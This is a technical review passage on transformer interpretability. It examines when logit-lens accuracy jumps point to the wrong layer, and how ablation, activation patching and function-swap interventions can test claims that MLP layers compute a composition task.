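In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) examined the first stage in Llama-2-7B more closely. When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, attention in layer 1 sends information from the earlier pieces to the last one. The MLP then combines this information with the last piece's embedding. They showed this with activation patching, so it is good evidence that attention can select information for an MLP layer to process in a model trained on text. A fixed probe that tests for the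 next token would probably miss this step, because the step produces a representation of the current word.

### When attention and MLP run in parallel

Some models, including GPT-J and Pythia, calculate attention and MLP outputs from the same input:

h″ = h + Attn(LN(h)) + MLP(LN(h))

In these models, no sublayer receives the vector h + Attn(LN(h)), so "after attention" isn't a separate stage. A researcher can still add the attention output first and unembed the result, but could just as well add the MLP output first.

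The order in which a researcher adds the sublayer outputs can determine which sublayer gets credit for the answer. Suppose the correct answer b has a logit of 0 and its rival a has a logit of 3. Attention and the MLP each add 2 to b and leave a unchanged. If the researcher adds the attention output first, b rises to 2 and passes a only after the MLP output raises it to 4, so the MLP gets the credit. If the MLP output is added first, attention gets it instead. It is safer to measure accuracy once per block and report each sublayer's effect on the logit difference. That effect doesn't depend on the order if both readings use the same scale factor.

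Nikankin and colleagues obtained similar results for arithmetic in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so MLP layers can also produce answers in parallel models, where the attention and MLP layers in a block read the same input. But an MLP layer in these models can use only what attention fetched in earlier blocks. A one-block parallel model whose attention weights depend only on position therefore couldn't solve the synthetic task. Its MLP layer would receive the current token but not the task token, so the final logits would be a sum of separate contributions from the two tokens, which can't represent two different bijections.

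## When does a jump in accuracy point to the wrong layer, and how can that be checked?

When the fixed probe's accuracy jumps after a layer, another layer may have computed the answer, either earlier in the stack or at another position. The jump may also come from a layer that only removed a competing token. Such an error matters most for Ramesh and colleagues' claim about composition if the jump points to the wrong type of layer. If the MLP layer in block 4 applied a function and the one in block 11 made the result readable, the jump would point to the wrong depth but the right type of layer.

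### When the answer changes form

A layer can write the answer in directions that don't affect the unembedding matrix's output, and a later layer can then move it into directions that do, without computing anything new. This can happen even in a model with two MLP layers and a two-dimensional residual stream.

Suppose the model has to apply either the identity or a function that swaps the tokens a and b. After attention, the first number in the stream is 1 for data token a and −1 for b, and the second is 1 for the identity and −1 for the swap. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for a and (−1, 0) for b, so the fixed probe depends only on the first number. The first MLP layer overwrites the second number with the correct answer, coded as 1 for a and −1 for b. The second MLP layer replaces the first number with the second.

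| Function | Data token | Correct answer | After attention | After the first MLP layer | After the second MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | a | a | (1, 1): a | (1, 1): a | (1, 1): a |
| Identity | b | b | (−1, 1): b | (−1, −1): b | (−1, −1): b |
| Swap | a | b | (1, −1): a | (1, −1): a | (−1, −1): b |
| Swap | b | a | (−1, −1): b | (−1, 1): b | (1, 1): a |

The fixed probe is right in two of the four cases before the second MLP layer and in all four after it. The whole gain of 50 percentage points is therefore credited to the second layer, although that layer only copies a number, which is a linear operation. The first layer did the lookup, which required combining its two inputs nonlinearly (for inputs s and t, the answer is |s + t| − 1). A trained linear probe would find the answer in that layer's output every time.

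Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) examines nine GPT-2 small-class models that differ only in their random seed. Through most of the network, intermediate results lay roughly at right angles to the unembedding rows, and only the last few MLP layers wrote the prediction in directions readable through the unembedding.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tried to trace connections between components in the middle of a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture. When he used the unembedding matrix to describe what one component writes, the description was almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with what the receiving component responds to. When he described both sides using the vectors that tokens produce at the receiving layer, the correlation rose to 0.28, and real connections scored higher than random ones of the same size in 76% of cases.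 He also found that three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear map of the vector it received. The second MLP layer in the example above is an extreme case of this.

Correcting for the change of form can move a result to an earlier layer. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the steps that turn "best" into "worst" appeared only in layers 9 to 11 with the ordinary logit lens, but became visible six layers earlier with a tuned lens. Part of that shift may come from the tuned lens's learned map itself. The correction doesn't always matter, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that predictions of rare tokens settle later than predictions of common ones in five Pythia models. With a tuned lens, the gap remained in every model, at 0.73 to 1.25 times its size under the logit lens.

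Small size and tied weights are weak reasons to think a model has less room for a change of form. Ramesh and colleagues could argue that such a model's vectors start out in token directions and must end there too, but Oskin's model also has tied weights, and the main composition model has about 85 directions that have no effect on the unembedding matrix's output.

The one-layer model provides a better answer to this objection, because it has no earlier MLP layer whose answer the single MLP layer could be converting. In the 12-layer model, accuracy could jump at a layer that only converts an earlier answer into a form the unembedding matrix can read. The jump would then appear at the wrong depth, and could even hide a lookup by an attention layer after the first block. This possibility casts doubt on the claim that MLP layers apply the functions in the deeper models, but not in the one-layer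 model.

### Directions the unembedding barely reads

When a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, every direction in the residual stream usually affects the logits to some extent, but some affect them very weakly. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) used a singular value decomposition to sort the directions in the LLaMA 2 models by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies them, and called the weakest 5% "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter model, these are 256 of the 5,120 directions.

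The model does use the dark part of the residual stream, since deleting it after an early layer made predictions much worse. Cancedda traced most of this damage to the marker at the start of each text. An early MLP layer writes a very large, almost entirely dark vector there, and attention heads attend to that position when there is nothing useful to fetch elsewhere. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

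Cancedda tested whether the dark directions also carry information about the particular text by swapping parts of the stream between texts. The swap left the start marker intact because its vector is the same in every text. The sharp loss specific to the dark directions disappeared. He concluded that their main function is to support the attention sink, although he had expected them to carry information over long distances.

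His result weakens the suspicion that models routinely store answers where the logit lens can't find them, but it leaves the question open for the composition model, whose unread directions make up most of the vector. The exchange would work well on that model. After each block, a researcher could swap the unread part of the vector at the reading position between two prompts with different answers. If swaps from block 4 onwards left the outputs unchanged, the later layers couldn't be converting an answer hidden in those directions. If the outputs changed, the unread part would contain something the later layers use, which could be the answer, the data token or the name of the function.

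### When attention copies a finished answer

In factual recall, the fixed probe can make attention appear to compute an answer that MLP layers had already prepared at the subject's position. *MicroLens* (2026), a tool that displays the logit lens for every layer and position, also shows attention carrying the information over and calls this a "handoff".

This error would make accuracy jump after attention, because the copied answers would already be in output form, but Ramesh and colleagues found the opposite. In the one-layer model, attention cannot copy a finished result, because it reads the vectors at earlier positions before any MLP layer has acted on them.

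In deeper models, attention could copy a finished result to the reading position in a form the fixed probe can't read, and a late MLP layer there could convert it into a form the probe can read. The jump in accuracy would then point to the wrong MLP layer and the wrong position.

Applying the fixed probe at the data token's position wouldn't reliably expose this, because the model has to predict a different token there and the looked-up result could be present without ranking first. An intervention would be more informative. In a prompt that names function F, the researcher replaces the vectors at the data token's position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that names function G. If the output is still F's result, the model applies the function at the reading position. If it becomes G's result, the model probably applied the function before the transfer, although the data token's position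 may also have passed on the name of G.

### When a layer removes what another wrote

A language model has far more hidden units and attention dimensions than the residual stream has room for, so Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components clear out old information to free up space. In the four-block model GELU-4L, for example, later attention heads removed most of what one early head had written. Janiak and colleagues measured how much this distorts direct logit attribution. Across 30 texts, the early head's apparent contributions had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the heads that erased its output. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61% of what the early head seemed to contribute.

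The early head also received misleading credit on other prompts. Regardless of its input, it appeared to support "State" after "I went to university at Michigan" and "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist".

Erasure is widespread in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring blocks add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each block's output tended to point partly opposite to that of the block before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Blocks further apart did not show this opposition. The pattern was absent early in training, developed during pretraining and was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. Both attention and MLP layers contributed to it.

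Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next filtering out the unsuitable ones. If so, a token that leads after one block may lead only temporarily, and a rise in the fixed probe's accuracy can disappear a block later. Researchers should therefore check whether the rise lasts.

Temporary candidates are unlikely to explain the jumps in accuracy that Ramesh and colleagues found. The jumps come in the last few blocks, and the final reading equals the model's own accuracy of nearly 100%, so later layers have little opportunity to undo them. Patrawala and colleagues also found no such pattern in GPT-2, whose design the composition model largely follows.

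An MLP layer could still get credit for an answer just by erasing a competing token. In the one-layer model, this can account for at most the 28% of cases that copying alone gets right, if the attention weights depend only on position. That limit doesn't hold for the deeper models.

### What ablation and patching measure

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces the output with the one from another prompt. Resample ablation also does this, but chooses the other prompt more or less at random, which removes the information specific to the original prompt while keeping the vector realistic.

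Ablation and patching can give different results for the same component. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) sets out the reason for a component that acts directly on the output. Write β for its effect per unit of activation, and α₁ and α₂ for its activations on the current prompt and on the other prompt. Then

change from ablation = −βα₁

change from patching = β(α₂ − α₁)

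Ablation measures a component's total contribution to the output, while patching measures how much that contribution differs between the two prompts. If β is 1 and the activation is 5 on both prompts, ablation lowers the output by 5 and patching doesn't change it. If the activations are 1 and −1, ablation lowers the output by 1 and patching lowers it by 2.

In the composition model, an attention layer delivers both the data token and the task token. If ablating the layer ruins the answer, the model needs at least one of these tokens, but the ablation doesn't show which. Patching the layer from a prompt that differs only in the function keeps the data token the same, so it tests only the selection of the function.

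Even a large ablation effect doesn't show what a component computes. In the two-dimensional example, removing either MLP layer leaves the model right in two of the four cases, so the layer that looks up the answer and the layer that copies it appear equally important.

A patch that changes nothing is also ambiguous. The component may have no influence on the answer, or its output may carry the same information on both prompts (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). Trying several other prompts can help tell these cases apart.

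Practical details can also change the result. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of ablating single attention heads in GPT-2 small. One was a natural-looking shortcut from existing code that intervened at the wrong point in the block. The two methods' results were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their top five heads by importance did not overlap. GPT-2 small also solved none of the paper's arithmetic problems, so an ablation could lower the log-probability of the correct answer but not the accuracy.

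### When later layers compensate

A component can matter in normal operation but seem unimportant when a researcher removes it, because other layers make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 32-layer version of the language model Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. They measured each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts in two ways: by unembedding its output, and by replacing that output with the layer's outputs from 15 other prompts.

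They expected replacing a layer's output to have an effect at least as large as the layer's direct contribution, since the replacement removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the effect was smaller. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less after the replacement.

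Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the answer's logit and a late MLP layer subtracts 1. If a researcher removes the attention layer's contribution, a later attention layer adds 2 more than usual and the MLP layer subtracts only 0.2. The answer's logit then falls by 1.2 instead of 4, so the removed layer appears less than a third as important as it was. The later layers restore 70% of the loss, which is about what McGrath and colleagues found for the middle layers.

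The cause is unknown. Researchers had suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

Compensation can make an ablation wrongly suggest that a layer is unimportant, even when the jump in accuracy points to the right layer. It doesn't alter the fixed probe's readings, because they come from the intact model. In the one-layer composition model, no later attention layer can take over, but the deeper models could have spare copies of a function or of the mechanism that selects it.

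Removing or replacing several components together reduces the problem. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) tests a Transformer with logic-like units in its MLP layers. Removing these units from one deep layer at a time did little damage. Removing them from all layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from the single-layer removals add up to only about 3.5 nats.

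Gurgurov and colleagues' experiments on script choice show the same need for larger sets. Patching five attention heads always switched the output to Devanagari, but patching only two or three almost never did. Patching all five for just the first token worked in 36% of cases. Setting ten heads to zero switched only 20% of outputs from Devanagari to Latin script, so other parts of the model could usually produce Devanagari without them.

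### Swapping functions in the composition model

A researcher can test Ramesh and colleagues' claim by changing only what attention delivers. The test uses two prompts that are identical except for one task token, which names the function F in the first and G in the second. In both prompts, the function applies to the data token x. The researcher runs both prompts up to the first result of the step that applies this function, so that the results written so far are the same. They then rerun the first prompt, replacing one attention layer's output at the reading position with its output from the second prompt.

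| Output after the swap | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| G(x) | The layer determines the result, by passing on either the choice of G or the finished result |
| F(x) | The layer doesn't carry the choice, other layers also deliver F, or later layers compensate |
| Another token | The later layers receive conflicting or unusual information |

The hand-built three-token model shows how two of these outcomes arise. F₁ maps the data token b to c, and F₂ maps it to a. Swapping the attention output changes the stream from b + F₁ to b + F₂. This activates the unit for b with F₂, so the answer becomes a. If another layer had already delivered F₁, the stream after the swap would be b + F₁ + F₂. Each function would suppress the other's unit, so the MLP layer would write nothing, and b, F₁ and F₂ would tie.

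In any one-layer model, this swap must produce G(x), so the result would be uninformative. The task token can reach the reading position only through the attention layer, so once that layer's output matches the second prompt's, the rest of the calculation does too. In a deeper model, the swap might not produce G(x). Even if it did, the result would not show whether the attention layer passed on the choice of function or a result that an earlier layer had already computed.

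A second data token, y, can separate these possibilities. The researcher runs two more prompts with y in place of x, one for F and one for G, and calculates

difference = attention output for G and y − attention output for F and y

The subtraction removes what the two outputs share, including the copy of y. The researcher then adds the difference to the attention output for F and x. If the layer passes on the choice of function, the difference replaces F with G, and later layers apply G to x to produce G(x). If the layer carries a finished result, the difference contains G(y), so the logit of G(y) should rise. The researcher has to choose tokens for which F(x), G(x) and G(y) are all different.

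The first outcome would strongly support Ramesh and colleagues' claim, especially if it held for most pairs of functions and data tokens. The second would show that the model had applied the function before the end of that attention layer. An earlier MLP layer could still have done it, so the researcher would need to repeat the test at earlier layers.

This version is informative even in the one-layer model. If that model's attention weights depend only on position, the difference is the same for every y, and the answer should always be G(x). Any other answer would suggest that the weights also depend on the data tokens.

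The same calculation on the whole residual stream can check whether accuracy jumps at the layer that computes the answer. After each sublayer, the researcher takes the stream for G with y, subtracts the stream for F with y, and adds the result to the stream for F with x. If the model has not yet applied the function, the output should be G(x). Once it has, the difference contains results for y, so the output should no longer match G(x). In the two-dimensional example, this change happens at the first MLP layer, which does the lookup, although the fixed probe's accuracy rises only at the second.

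The jump in the fixed probe's accuracy points to the right layer if the outputs change at that same late MLP layer. If they change much earlier, the late layer only converts an existing answer into a form the probe can decode. The test works whichever directions of the residual stream hold the answer, because the model's own later layers decode it.

This check assumes that the vectors for a function and a data token combine roughly by addition, and adding a difference may create a vector that the model never normally produces. Later attention layers can also bring in F again from the original prompt, so the researcher would have to stop them from attending to the task token or add the corresponding difference in those layers too.

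### How often readings and interventions agree

Several recent papers compare readings through the output matrix with interventions on the same model, and find poor agreement when they compare all the layers. *reward-lens* (2026) examines ArmoRM, a reward model, which scores responses instead of predicting tokens. For one pair of responses in each of six categories, the paper ranks the model's 64 attention and MLP layers by their direct contribution to the score and by the effect of patching them. The average rank correlation was −0.027, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

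In another reward model, Skywork, the last three MLP layers made the largest direct contributions on one pair, but patching had the largest effects at the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer. The final MLP layer contributed 5.60 directly, while patching the first MLP layer changed the score by 30.31.

These results don't show that the score is computed in the first layers, because every later layer depends on what those layers write, and replacing their outputs can disrupt almost any calculation. An intervention can therefore point to a layer that is too early. The fixed probe favours late layers, and can point to one that is too late, because direct readings leave out indirect contributions. McGrath and colleagues also found that early layers had large effects when ablated but almost no direct effect on the output.

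*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), a study of how models fail on altered inputs, reports a similar gap. Signs of failure became clear in late layers, but restoring the vectors from the unaltered input repaired the most failures in early layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, restoring them in the first third of the network repaired 73.1% of failures, compared with 71.1% in the middle third and 42.3% in the last. Patching with random vectors repaired 20.5%, so part of the effect may not have come from the restored information.

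Trained probes don't reliably point to the same layer as interventions either. In every pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests, the layer with the highest probe accuracy differed from the layer where removing the probe's direction did the most damage. According to the paper, that removal shouldn't be treated as a test of what the model needs, because the same information may remain readable in other directions.

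Agreement can be better for individual components. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that direct logit attribution and ablation gave strongly aligned estimates of how much single attention heads matter. Oskin used attribution to find the components behind individual predictions, then set all the others at that position to zero. In his main model, eight hidden units or attention channels were typically enough to produce the same token. In tests on 115 predictions, eight random components were never enough. But he left the earlier positions intact, so the eight he found may depend on results that other components computed there.

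A patching result can appear to agree with an attribution result without testing it. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies 50 small two-layer models that predict a property of elliptic curves. The second MLP layer contributed 3.2 times as much as the first, as measured by direct attribution. Patching the residual stream in the second layer affected the output only at the position from which the model reads its prediction. This confirms that the information has to be at that position by then, but it doesn't separate the MLP layer's contribution from everything else in the stream.

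*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a more specific intervention on a Transformer trained on Sudoku-type puzzles. The experiment used 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit, and set the final-layer units associated with one of those cells to their average activations. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 for that cell but changed by only 0.66 for the other. Signals from the middle layers already ranked the correct digit first, so the final-layer units made the model output an answer that earlier layers had largely computed.

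As a similar control for the composition model, a researcher could ablate the hidden units that the key-value decomposition picks out for one pair of a function and a data token, then compare the drop in accuracy on that pair with the drop on the other 209. If accuracy fell only on the chosen pair, that would show that the model relies on those units for that entry of the lookup table. The units could still be converting a result from an earlier layer, and the test with y would be needed to rule that out.
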